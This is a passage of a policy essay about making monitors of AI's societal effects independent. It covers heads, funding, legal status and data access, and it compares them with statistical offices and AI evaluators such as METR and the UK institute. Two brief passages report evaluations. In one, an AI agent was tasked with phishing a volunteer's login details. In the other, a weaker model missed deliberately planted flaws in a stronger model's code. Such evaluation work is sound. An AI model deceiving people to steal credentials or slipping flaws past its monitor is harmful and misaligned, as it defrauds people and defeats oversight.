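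In December 2025 WIRED reported that, according to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. The four said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team, according to WIRED's summary in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

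OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Both accounts could be partly true, because a team with more subjects to cover may publish less on the awkward ones. The four sources were anonymous, and Cunningham's message became public only through them. But he did leave, he was writing to people who knew the team's work, and he had little obvious to gain by criticizing his employer on the way out.

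The economists had also recently changed teams. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI disbanded their previous team, which had studied whether the world was ready for advanced AI. Companies often reorganize, so the move alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. A government that broke up a statistical office's price department, however, could expect questions in parliament.

### Outside evaluators

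Most outside evaluators need something from the companies they assess. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors the developers choose. "Entirely" goes too far, since government institutes test models too, but the objection to developers choosing their evaluators is sound. A developer that can do so can quietly drop one who was too strict, and other evaluators will notice and be tempted to be more lenient. Accountants face the same temptation with the companies they audit.

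METR, a nonprofit research group in California, is one of the best-known evaluators. For the British summit that launched the UK institute, it helped show what AI agents could do at the time. It told one agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not set up an email account or build a realistic fake website.

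METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credit. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs access to unreleased models and internal information about how a company trained them. When METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. It said the other reports on its website had not required this approval.

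The disclosure lets readers judge the report accordingly, and OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. But a company that can approve a report can also hold it back, and readers might not know it existed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators would see far more than they do now, but they would depend on the company for workspace as well as data.

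### Researchers who don't ask permission

Researchers can avoid this dependence by collecting data without the company's help, as Cavallo did when he took prices from supermarket websites. Social media companies have sometimes reacted harshly to researchers who do this.

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who studied political advertising on the site. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and sent the copies to the researchers. Facebook said the extension broke its rules and collected data about people who had not consented, and that the company was acting in line with a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The researchers said Facebook wanted to silence them because they had exposed problems with its ads. A senior official at the commission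 then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Facebook had some reason to worry about privacy, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal had also begun with an academic who collected data through an app. But the volunteers in New York had chosen to share what they saw, and the commission's letter removed the company's best argument.

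In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had accused it of tolerating hateful posts. X claimed that the group had collected posts in breach of X's terms of service and improperly obtained data from a commercial service, and that the resulting reports had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X had sued to punish the group for its speech. X said it would appeal.

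The group campaigns against X's policies, so readers had reason to check its figures. But X sued over how the group got its data, not for defamation. X could therefore attack unwelcome findings without having to prove them false, as the Greek prosecutors did when they charged Georgiou with skipping a board vote. Even if such a lawsuit fails, a small research group has to spend time and money on its defense.

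An AI monitor that gathered its own data could run into the same trouble. If people who had been refused benefits forwarded their letters to the example monitor, the welfare department might object on privacy grounds, and the software company might object on the basis of its contract.

### Who controls what

The table shows who could interfere with each kind of body in late 2026. The last row gives the European rules for statistical offices for comparison.

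| Body | Who chooses the head | Who pays | Who holds the source data | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government, about £66 million a year | AI developers, who share models voluntarily | The institute, for sensitive results, and in practice the government it belongs to |
| US center (CAISSI) | The Commerce Department, with White House involvement | The federal government, $10 million a year | AI developers, who share models voluntarily | White House officials, who did so in 2026 |
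| Company measures (Anthropic, OpenAI) | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| METR | Its own board | Mainly donors, with free access from some companies | AI developers, for unreleased models | A developer, if approval is a condition of access |
| Statistical office under the European Code | The government, but the law must limit the grounds for dismissal | The government | The office, other public bodies and firms | Nobody outside the office |

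Company measures look worst in the table because the company appears in every column. But that makes the conflict of interest easy to see, and few readers will mistake Anthropic's figures for official statistics. A government institute that describes itself as independent can mislead people more, because they may assume it has the protections in the last row. METR depends least on governments and company money, but a developer can end METR's pre-release testing by not offering it the next model.

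### Where the comparison with statistical agencies fails

Long data series help outsiders detect interference with statistical offices. Anyone can test Trump's charge against the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, by looking at two decades of the bureau's revisions. AI evaluators, by contrast, keep replacing their tests because models soon master the old ones. Someone who suspects that a result was too favorable to a developer therefore often has no earlier results from the same test to compare it with.

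Definitions are also less settled in AI evaluation than in official statistics. Argentina's critics could appeal to international guidance on how often to update an inflation basket, but in 2024 the UK institute wrote that its field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". An evaluator under pressure can therefore choose a lenient test without breaking any rule, and a developer can plausibly call a strict one unscientific.

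Statisticians usually protect themselves by publishing their methods, but doing the same with an AI test can damage it, because a model trained on the questions will score well whatever its real abilities. Scale therefore kept its DualChem questions out of the models' reach. Statistical offices have a milder version of this problem. Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, had to hide which shops its price collectors visited, but it could still explain its formula. Describing an AI test in detail, however, may give away much of the answer.

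AI monitors also have far fewer sources of data than statistical agencies. So many employers answer the US jobs survey that one refusal makes almost no difference to the total. Only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models, so if one refuses, much of the data is missing. Employers who answer the survey also have little stake in the national total, while an AI developer that shares a model knows that the report will be about its own product.

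Companies as well as ministers therefore have a motive to interfere, and the two can act together or against each other. The reported White House request to withhold models from Britain would have used American companies to restrict another country's monitor. Companies may also support a monitor, as OpenAI did when it called for more money for the US center. A developer may want a credible government tester because the tester's approval reassures customers, or because the developer expects the same tests to slow down a rival.

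### Who measures human influence

None of the bodies described here publishes a regular figure for how much influence people keep over the institutions that govern them. The government institutes and METR mostly test what AI systems can do, such as attack a computer network or help a novice with dangerous chemistry. Some tests concern human control. In one that the UK institute described in 2024, the nonprofit Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberately planted flaws, and the weaker model missed them around half the time. This result is evidence about whether people could supervise such systems, but it doesn't show how often anyone does so in a bank or a welfare office.

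The institute's 2024 plans included studying which tasks people use AI for at home and at work, which comes closer. Economists' work tracking jobs also comes closer, though the Institute of Directors, a British business association, notes that the government's AI Economics Institute was housed in the department that Burnham abolished. But someone can keep a job and lose influence in it. If the example monitor's welfare department kept the same number of officials but they examined 35 percent of decisions instead of all of them, employment figures would not change.

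Anthropic's indices come closest, since both try to distinguish work that people direct from work they hand over to AI. They cover the users of one product and the research of one company. A person who receives a decision letter drafted by AI doesn't count as a user and wouldn't appear in either index. The welfare department's count of signatures, which gave 60 percent, has the same weakness as the index of Anthropic's research, because both rely on the organization using the AI to report how much control its people have kept.

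## Choosing the legal status, the head and the funding

Whoever creates the example monitor can settle its legal status, head and funding before its first report gives anyone a reason to attack them.

### Where the monitor belongs

The welfare ministry could set up a monitoring unit within weeks, and the unit would have the computer logs from its first day, as well as the minister's attention. According to a World Bank blog post on national statistical offices, governments often underfund offices that stand apart from the ministries and ignore their figures. One head of an office described the struggle as "how to keep an arm's length from the hand that feeds us". But a minister can order a unit to stop publishing, as the White House did with the US testing center, and this unit would be reporting on its own employer. Moving it to another ministry would help only a little, because the whole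 cabinet has an interest in defending a promise of human review.

A body that answers to parliament is harder to silence. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, wanted to lay two reports about the Charity Commission before Parliament. The Commission challenged her decision in court, which in effect blocked the reports. The House of Commons intervened so that she could lay them on 9 September 2025, and the High Court later dismissed the Commission's case, according to UK Parliament's *Charity Commission Board must take responsibility for 'staggering' decision*. A charity would have had to fight the case alone. But the MPs were overruling a regulator, and they might be less willing to intervene over a report that embarrassed ministers, whose party usually holds the majority.

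No single minister can control an international body, but it depends on governments for data. Eurostat, for example, visited Greece many times and still missed much of the misreporting. International status would suit a monitor that compares countries better than one that needs a single department's logs.

A university or a charity can start work without legislation, and no government appoints its head. During Argentina's years of false inflation figures, Cavallo's project at MIT could publish its own estimates while the government fined consultants in Buenos Aires for publishing theirs. But Cavallo took his prices from public websites, whereas benefit files are confidential. A university would need the department's consent to see them, and the department could withdraw it after the first critical report.

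The monitor could also join the national statistical office, which already has trained staff and legal protection. The risk is that the office would give the monitor's work low priority. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) promised to cut its output by 10 percent in 2026 to repair core figures such as GDP and employment. According to its press release on the cuts, the ONS ended its analysis of the night-time economy and reduced its main wellbeing dashboard from quarterly to annual. This was a defensible choice by statisticians, not interference, but a new quarterly figure on benefit decisions would be an obvious candidate for the next round of cuts.

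For the example monitor, a separate body answering to parliament looks best, provided the law also gives it the logs.

### How four legal systems protect statisticians

Canada's experience shows that custom gives a statistical agency little protection. Statistics Canada had an excellent reputation, but its law placed the chief statistician under a minister's direction and let the cabinet set the census questions. In 2010 Stephen Harper's government made the long census form voluntary. The form had gone to one household in five and asked about income, education and housing. The government argued that the state should not threaten people with jail for refusing to describe their homes. Elected politicians are entitled to make that political judgment.

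The interference was in how the government defended the decision. Tony Clement, the minister responsible, suggested that the statisticians were satisfied with a voluntary survey. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, could not contradict Clement in public because his advice to the minister was confidential, so he resigned on 21 July 2010. In his resignation statement, he wrote that a voluntary survey could not replace a mandatory census.

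The voluntary 2011 survey went to one household in three, but only about 69 percent answered, compared with about 94 percent in 2006. Sending out more forms reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias that arises if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. Statistics Canada withheld results for about a quarter of the country's municipalities because the data were too unreliable. A new government restored the mandatory form for the 2016 census.

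In 2017 Parliament amended the law. The chief statistician now decides on methods and serves a term of up to five years, which the cabinet can end early only for cause. A minister can still direct the agency on which statistics to produce, but the chief statistician can insist that the instruction be put in writing and made public. That rule would have prevented Clement from leaving it unclear who wanted the change. The cabinet still sets the census questions, so a future government could remove most of them, though it would have to do so openly.

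Britain made its statisticians answerable to parliament in 2008. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, describes itself as an independent statutory body that reports directly to the legislatures of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. But its founding law makes an exception for the Retail Prices Index, an old measure of inflation. If the Bank of England finds that a change to the index would seriously harm holders of certain government bonds, the change needs the finance minister's consent. Ministers have used this power to delay a reform of the index until 2030. The exception protects investors from a sudden loss, but it also lets the government veto improvements to an index that affects what it pays on some of its own debt.

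| Law | Who decides on methods | Who appoints the head | Grounds for early dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, since 2008 | The statisticians, except for certain changes to one inflation index | The monarch, on the prime minister's advice | Those in the terms of appointment |
| EU regulation, since 2015 | The head of the national office alone | Each government, on professional criteria | None that compromise professional independence |
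| Canada before 2017 | The statisticians by custom, the minister in law | The cabinet | None needed |
| Canada since 2017 | The chief statistician | The cabinet | Cause |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | The bureau, under government-wide statistical rules | The president, with the Senate's consent | None needed |

Of the laws in the table, the EU regulation protects the head most explicitly, and a government that broke it could be taken to the EU's Court of Justice. But all of them leave the appointment of the head to the government.

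### Whom a US president can dismiss

The US Constitution may prevent Congress from copying the European or Canadian rule on dismissal. The leading case is now the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June, six of the nine justices ruled that this restriction was unconstitutional, reasoning that the president answers for everyone who exercises executive power and must therefore be free to remove them. They also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

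The ruling rests on the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against businesses, and sue them for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Five of the six justices, all except Clarence Thomas, joined a passage that leaves the outer limits of executive power undecided. The passage cites an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can serve Congress instead of the president. It also leaves open the position of the Federal Reserve and some specialized courts.

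Nobody therefore knows yet whether Congress can protect the head of an agency that only collects and publishes figures from dismissal. The ruling did not affect the post of labor statistics commissioner, from which Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, because the law sets a four-year term for the commissioner but does not require a president to show specific grounds for dismissal.

Congress could keep the president from firing the head of a US monitor by placing the monitor in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. That office's head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But the Supreme Court has held since 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the monitor could not fine a department that withheld its logs. Giving a monitor in the executive branch the power to sue for data would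 make it more like the Federal Trade Commission and weaken the case for protecting its head from removal. Congress could limit this effect by having another agency bring the lawsuits.

Procedural rules also offer some protection. On the day of the Slaughter decision, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor for cause because the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Notice periods offer less protection. The law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and fraud in a department, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving that notice.

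### The head of the monitor

A head whom the welfare minister picks alone will look beholden to the minister, even if she is honest. Parliament can approve the nominee, or a selection panel can assess the candidates first. Britain uses a panel but not parliamentary approval for its National Statistician. The prime minister advised the king to appoint André Loranger in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National Statistician* (2026). MPs take no part in that recruitment because the job is a civil service post, though a member of the relevant committee sits on the panel that selects the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of government correspondence (2025). Parliamentary approval can leave a post empty for months, and an acting head who hopes for the permanent job has reason to please whoever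 makes the appointment. The law could let the deputy take over automatically, with the same protection as the head.

For the head of an AI monitor, links to companies matter as much as party politics. People who understand the software may have worked for its makers, so a blanket ban on former employees would leave few candidates. It would also give officials a respectable excuse to reject someone they dislike for other reasons. The law should instead require the head to sell any shares in AI companies and to stay out of reports on a former employer for some years, and it should set these terms before anyone applies.

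In a country that votes every four years, a six-year term means a government that wins one election can normally appoint at most one head. The term should not be renewable, because a head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the government as the first ends. But a six-year term may leave the country stuck with a poor head. The head must therefore be removable for serious incompetence or misconduct, after a hearing and with published reasons, but not for the content of any report or for any revision made under published methods.

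The law should also require the government to pay the head's legal costs. Andreas Georgiou faced proceedings for fifteen years, long after he had left office. If a defense costs 60,000 a year, the total over fifteen years would be 900,000, which few public servants could afford. Cover should therefore continue after the head leaves and include civil suits as well as criminal charges. Taxpayers will reasonably object to paying for a dishonest head's defense, so the head should have to repay the money after a final finding that he or she knowingly published false figures. Requiring repayment after any conviction would have punished Georgiou for years before the Greek Supreme Court annulled his.

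The law should also state that no board votes on findings, because Georgiou was convicted for publishing without a board vote. Boards do suit some public bodies, such as regulators, which have to weigh competing interests when they decide how to treat a company. Several members may do that better than one. On 30 September 2026 Britain replaced its information commissioner, who alone held all the powers of the data protection regulator, with a commission whose members decide collectively, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*. A monitor answers questions of evidence, so its board needs power over the budget and the management but not over its findings.

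### Money after an unwelcome report

Suppose the example monitor costs 4 million a year, with 3 million spent on staff and 1 million on visits to benefit offices. The logs record which files an official opened, but the monitor has to visit to learn whether that official had the authority and the time to change the outcome. After the monitor reports that officials properly examined 35 percent of decisions, the government wants to cut its budget by a quarter, which is what the visits cost. If the monitor gives up the visits, it can count only opened files, and its figure rises to 45 percent. The government would then have raised the reported figure by ten percentage points without giving any instruction about methods.

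The table shows how much money the monitor would have under six arrangements if the government cut its funding to 3 million a year as soon as the rules allowed. In the row for the percentage levy, the companies' sales of AI systems to public bodies fall from 8 billion to 6 billion because the report makes other departments cautious.

| Source of money | Year after the report | Total over five years | How an opponent can reduce it |
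|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 3 million | 15 million | Propose less in the next budget |
| Five-year grant with three years left | 4 million | 18 million | Wait for the renewal |
| Budget voted five years ahead | 4 million | 19 million | Repeal earlier votes, or wait |
| Levy of 0.05 percent on AI sales to public bodies | 3 million | 15 million | Do nothing, since lower sales reduce it |
| Levy that must raise 4 million | 4 million | 20 million | Change the law |
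| Endowment of 100 million earning 4 percent | 4 million | 20 million | Win over the trustees |

An annual budget lets elected politicians regularly check whether the work is worth the money, but it also lets the welfare minister punish the monitor within a year and present the cut as a saving. A five-year grant delays the punishment but gives the monitor a reason to go easy on the department in the last year before renewal. Voting each year's money five years ahead removes that deadline, because no single report decides the next grant.

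A levy makes the companies that profit from automation pay for monitoring it. If the levy is a percentage of sales, the monitor earns more when departments buy more AI, a conflict of interest for a body that measures how much people still decide. A few large suppliers could also pay late or challenge the levy in court. The law can reduce both problems by fixing the total, having the treasury advance the money, and requiring the companies to pay their shares to the treasury.

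An endowment is the source of funding least affected by an unwelcome report, but it costs 25 years of spending up front. A market fall of 20 percent would cut the income to 3.2 million, and inflation erodes the fund unless the trustees reinvest some of the return. If an AI company's founder funded the endowment with shares in the company, the monitor would get richer as the company replaced more officials, so the trustees would have to sell the shares before the first report.

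Whatever the source, a monitor's funding has to arrive without a request from its head. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. This was supposed to protect it, but in February 2025 its new acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

Underfunding damages statistics even when nobody is hostile to the agency. Nigeria waited 20 years to update the base of its national accounts, then announced that its economy was almost 60 percent bigger than earlier estimates (IMF 2025). The old figures had missed more than a third of the economy, an error that no rule on dismissals would have prevented.

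### Do independent offices publish more accurate figures?

The cross-country evidence is thin. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, compared the official GDP of 195 countries from 2013 to 2019 with the GDP predicted from satellite measurements of light at night. A country that reports a GDP of 120 billion when the prediction is 100 billion has a positive gap. They then tested whether the gap was smaller where the statistical office was more independent, but only African countries had a score for independence.

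The table gives their estimates, which all adjust for differences between years. Each estimate is the change in the gap, in standard deviations, when independence rises by one standard deviation. A negative number means that more independent offices had smaller gaps.

| Measure of light | Countries whose official GDP was | Estimate | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | above the prediction | 0.035 | 0.039 | 110 |
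| Average brightness | below the prediction | −0.113 | 0.067 | 51 |
| Total light per area | above the prediction | −0.101 | 0.124 | 61 |
| Total light per area | below the prediction | −0.434 | 0.111 | 100 |

An estimate generally has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the last estimate meets that threshold, and it comes from a robustness check, not the main analysis. Briviba and colleagues conclude that they found no effect of independence and warn against reading any of their results as causal.

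This is also weak evidence against independence. Each observation is one country in one year, so the 110 observations could come from as few as 16 countries. The gap also includes differences that don't come from manipulation, since a farming economy emits less light than an industrial one. The test covers only GDP, so it would have missed Greece's false deficit figures.

The World Bank post reports the opposite pattern, that African countries with more independent offices have better statistics overall, though it notes that cause and effect are hard to separate. Both studies take their independence scores from the same index, which also counts whether an office has enough money to collect and publish its data. Some of the World Bank's correlation may therefore exist because better-funded offices do better work.

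The case histories are more useful for seeing what happens without protection than for judging how often a good law prevents interference. In Argentina, reported inflation fell within weeks after the government replaced the person who calculated it. But the histories come from three or four countries that became famous for interference, and prevented interference rarely makes the news.

### Who holds the monitor to account

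An insulated body can still be badly run. In Britain, important figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), including those from its main employment survey, recently became unreliable. The committee of MPs that oversees the statistical system found a toxic culture among senior managers and criticized both the UK Statistics Authority's board and the Cabinet Office for failing to act, according to UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026). The committee did not blame political pressure for the unreliable figures.

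The board oversaw the ONS and also housed the regulator that judges official statistics, and these two jobs conflicted. In 2019, MPs called for UK Parliament to split the Authority in two. *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority* (Lievesley, 2024) proposed a milder change, a law making clear that the regulator reports separately, not through the National Statistician. Ministers agreed in principle in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to the Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority*. By November 2026 they had promised only to look again at the leadership structure, according to UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). A new monitor can avoid this conflict by keeping its overseers out of its management from the start.

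The justices in *Trump v. Slaughter* objected that shielding officials from the president does not free them from politics, and often just makes them more obedient to Congress, so voters no longer know whom to blame. This argument is strong for officials who can fine a company but weaker for a monitor that can only publish, because the minister can still disagree with the figure and voters can still hold the minister responsible for how the department treats them.

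Parliament can also hold the monitor to account for everything except the figure itself, including whether it met its deadlines, treated its staff properly and corrected its mistakes. The people affected should have a say in what the monitor measures. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) similarly asked the new National Statistician to let users see how the statistical system sets its priorities and play a meaningful part in shaping them. Benefit claimants, for example, might want to know how often an official changes the decision, which the share of examined cases doesn't show.

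The objection becomes strong again if a law attaches automatic consequences to the monitor's figure. Suppose the department had to switch off its software whenever the share of properly examined decisions fell below 30 percent. A routine revision from 35 to 29 percent, caused by late logs from a few offices, would then halt benefit payments across the country. Ministers would fairly demand some control over such a figure, and they would have far more reason to interfere with it. If the law instead required the minister to answer each report in parliament within 60 days, it would put pressure on the department and leave the decision with someone voters can remove.

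## Securing data, methods and release dates in advance

Even with a protected head and secure funding, a monitor cannot publish without data. Suppose the law gives the example monitor no right to the welfare department's logs, and the department sends them as a courtesy. After the first critical report, the department's lawyers start a privacy review. The next logs arrive in a new format, and nobody has time to explain it. The monitor misses two quarterly reports. Because no minister has given an order or dismissed anyone, outsiders may conclude that the monitor is badly run, whereas in Argentina and the United States the public heard about the intervention within hours.

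A partial withdrawal may suit the department even better, because the monitor still publishes a figure. Suppose each of the country's ten regions handles 20,000 of the 200,000 decisions, and two regions where officials properly examined only 10 percent stop sending logs. The monitor loses 40,000 decisions, of which 4,000 counted as examined. Its published share rises from 35 percent to 41 percent (66,000 of 160,000), although every log it received is accurate.

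Companies can withdraw data just as easily. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered a replacement to approved academic and nonprofit researchers, which left out most news organizations. The European Commission had opened an investigation that April, partly over the planned closure, because EU law now gives researchers some right to platform data.

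### Five ways to get data

A statutory duty to report covers everyone the law names, including those with something to hide. In Britain, the ONS can require data from larger businesses, and refusing is an offense. It can also request data from government departments, and if a department refuses without good reason, the UK Statistics Authority may lay the request and the reply before Parliament. Setting up a reporting duty can be expensive. California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026), a cost analysis of an early version of the state's new law on layoff notices, estimated a one-time cost of $1.8 million and ongoing costs of at least $400,000 a year. To end the duty, a government has to change the law in public, though it can also quietly stop enforcing it.

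Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results for free. The platform then has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers have been able to apply for nonpublic data since October 2025. That December the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 covers only research into risks that platforms create for society, so the example monitor could not use it to get the welfare department's logs.

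A contract can cover anything both sides agree on, but it binds only companies that choose to sign. It costs little beyond legal work, and the company can let it expire.

The monitor could also run its own survey of officials. Sending questionnaires to 2,000 of them at 40 each would cost 80,000 a quarter, or 320,000 a year. If half of them answered and 35 percent of those described a proper examination, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. That margin assumes the officials who reply are typical. Those who approve drafts unread have good reason not to reply, and the department could discourage replies by telling its staff that the questionnaire is a waste of working time.

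Buying data is quick, but the seller decides what to collect and what to charge. In 2023 X ended the free data access that many researchers relied on. WIRED reported that the cheapest package for large users would cost $42,000 a month. If the example monitor's annual budget of 4 million were in dollars, a year's access would take about an eighth of it.

| Route | Coverage | Cost to the monitor | How it can end |
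|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | Everyone the law names | High at first, then low | Parliament repeals it, or nobody enforces it |
| Article 40 | Very large platforms and search engines in the EU | Applications and secure storage | The regulator withdraws approval, or the platform wins an objection |
| Contract | Companies that sign | Legal work | The company cancels or does not renew |
| Own survey | People who answer | High, every quarter | The employer discourages answers, or the money runs out |
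| Purchase | Whatever the seller collects | The seller's price | The seller raises the price or drops the product |

The example monitor needs the statutory duty to get the department's logs, and a contract with the software supplier to get records that only the supplier holds. A survey can add information that the logs don't contain, such as whether officials feel free to overrule the software.

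### Laws that make firms report AI's effects on jobs

A legal reporting requirement can fail to produce any data. Since March 2025, New York has required employers filing mass-layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and to name the technology. More than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026).

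This could be partly true. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that economists noted in the autumn that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale. But *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that AI was the cited reason for 142,393 US job cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, in a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. That count covers the whole country and a later period, so it doesn't prove that any New York employer hid anything. Still, zero out of 160 is hard to believe. Investors may welcome news that software is replacing staff, but an employer that ticks the box on a state form gets only awkward questions.

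Other states and Congress have proposed or passed stronger versions. The table gives the status of the main ones in early December 2026 and how much AI must have contributed before a firm has to report it.

| Measure | Firms report cuts in which AI was | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | a contributor | In force since March 2025 |
| Connecticut layoff notice | "a contributing factor" | In force since 1 October 2026 |
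| California SB 951 | the cause "in whole or in substantial part" | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | the cause "in full or in part" | Passed, awaiting the governor |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | "substantially" the reason | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | "a substantial factor" | Draft published in June 2026 |

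These wordings can produce very different numbers. Suppose a call center lays off 100 of its 1,000 staff after losing a big customer, and can manage with 900 because a chatbot now answers a third of the calls. The firm would report 100 layoffs under the New York act because AI is part of the reason. In California, it could argue that the lost customer was the main reason and report none. At a Senate hearing in July, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

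California's law also covers only large, sudden cuts. Employers must already give notice when they lay off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more staff. Under the new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), a notice of layoffs caused by AI must also identify the jobs, the functions that software will take over and the type of system. The state will publish quarterly totals. National Law Review's *California Expands Cal-WARN Notice Requirements for AI-Related Workforce Reductions* gives a start date of 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but the text sets no special date, and most California laws start in January.

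A firm that replaces 400 clerks with software by not filling their jobs when they leave would send no layoff notice. The law only calls for the state to study such hiring freezes by 2028. Layoff notices would also miss changes in what people do at work, which experts cited in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) think may matter more than mass unemployment.

New York's AI Labor Information Act comes closer to measuring human influence. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require publicly traded firms and those with more than 50 staff to report every March how many people AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire and which vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. They would also have to provide "information regarding any human oversight" of their AI. Under that wording, a company could simply write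 that staff review all results, which would be no better a measure than the welfare department's count of signatures.

The bill has two other weaknesses. The fine is at most $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, and the state must waive or reduce it if the firm complies within 90 days. The state's report would come out as late as the end of June, so a job lost in January 2027 might not appear until almost eighteen months later. Both houses approved the bill in the rush at the end of the session (Post Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Seyfarth (2026), a law firm, warned that such bills could remain undecided until the end of December.

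Six bills on AI and work appeared in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. GovAI, a research organization, doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), listed companies and federal agencies would report within 30 days of each quarter's end, and the labor secretary would publish the results and the underlying data within 60. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report. The law firm Jackson Lewis (2025), in its summary of the Senate version, notes that companies could comply by answering existing government surveys, which would reduce the cost.

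The House bill gives the work to the commissioner of labor statistics, the position McEntarfer held until Trump dismissed her. It also requires the secretary to prepare the reports "in consultation with" the heads of the White House budget office and the federal personnel office. Their offices know a lot about federal employment, but both heads are political appointees, and consulting them would let them see and question the findings before release.

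Two other bills are narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect its own data on AI at work, starting within 18 months. A House committee approved it 19 to 14 in June 2026, according to the CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel. According to FedScoop, the Workforce Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would have the Department of Labor gather data from employers. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists that scheme as voluntary, so employers could stop taking part without explanation.

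Federal law could also override the state duties. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress block unduly burdensome state AI laws, though it also called for more federal tracking of AI's effects on work. The draft published in June would leave states free to regulate AI in employment, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act will require employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI on them, but it does not require them to count the jobs affected.

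All the measures that rely on firms to name a cause have the same flaw, because the firm has to judge its own motives and knows how the answer will look. It is better to ask firms for facts they already record, such as how many people do each job and when new software arrived, and let analysts estimate the effect. At the Senate hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center proposed linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages. The example monitor likewise asks the welfare department for logs instead of an opinion about how well officials supervise the software.

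### Contract terms

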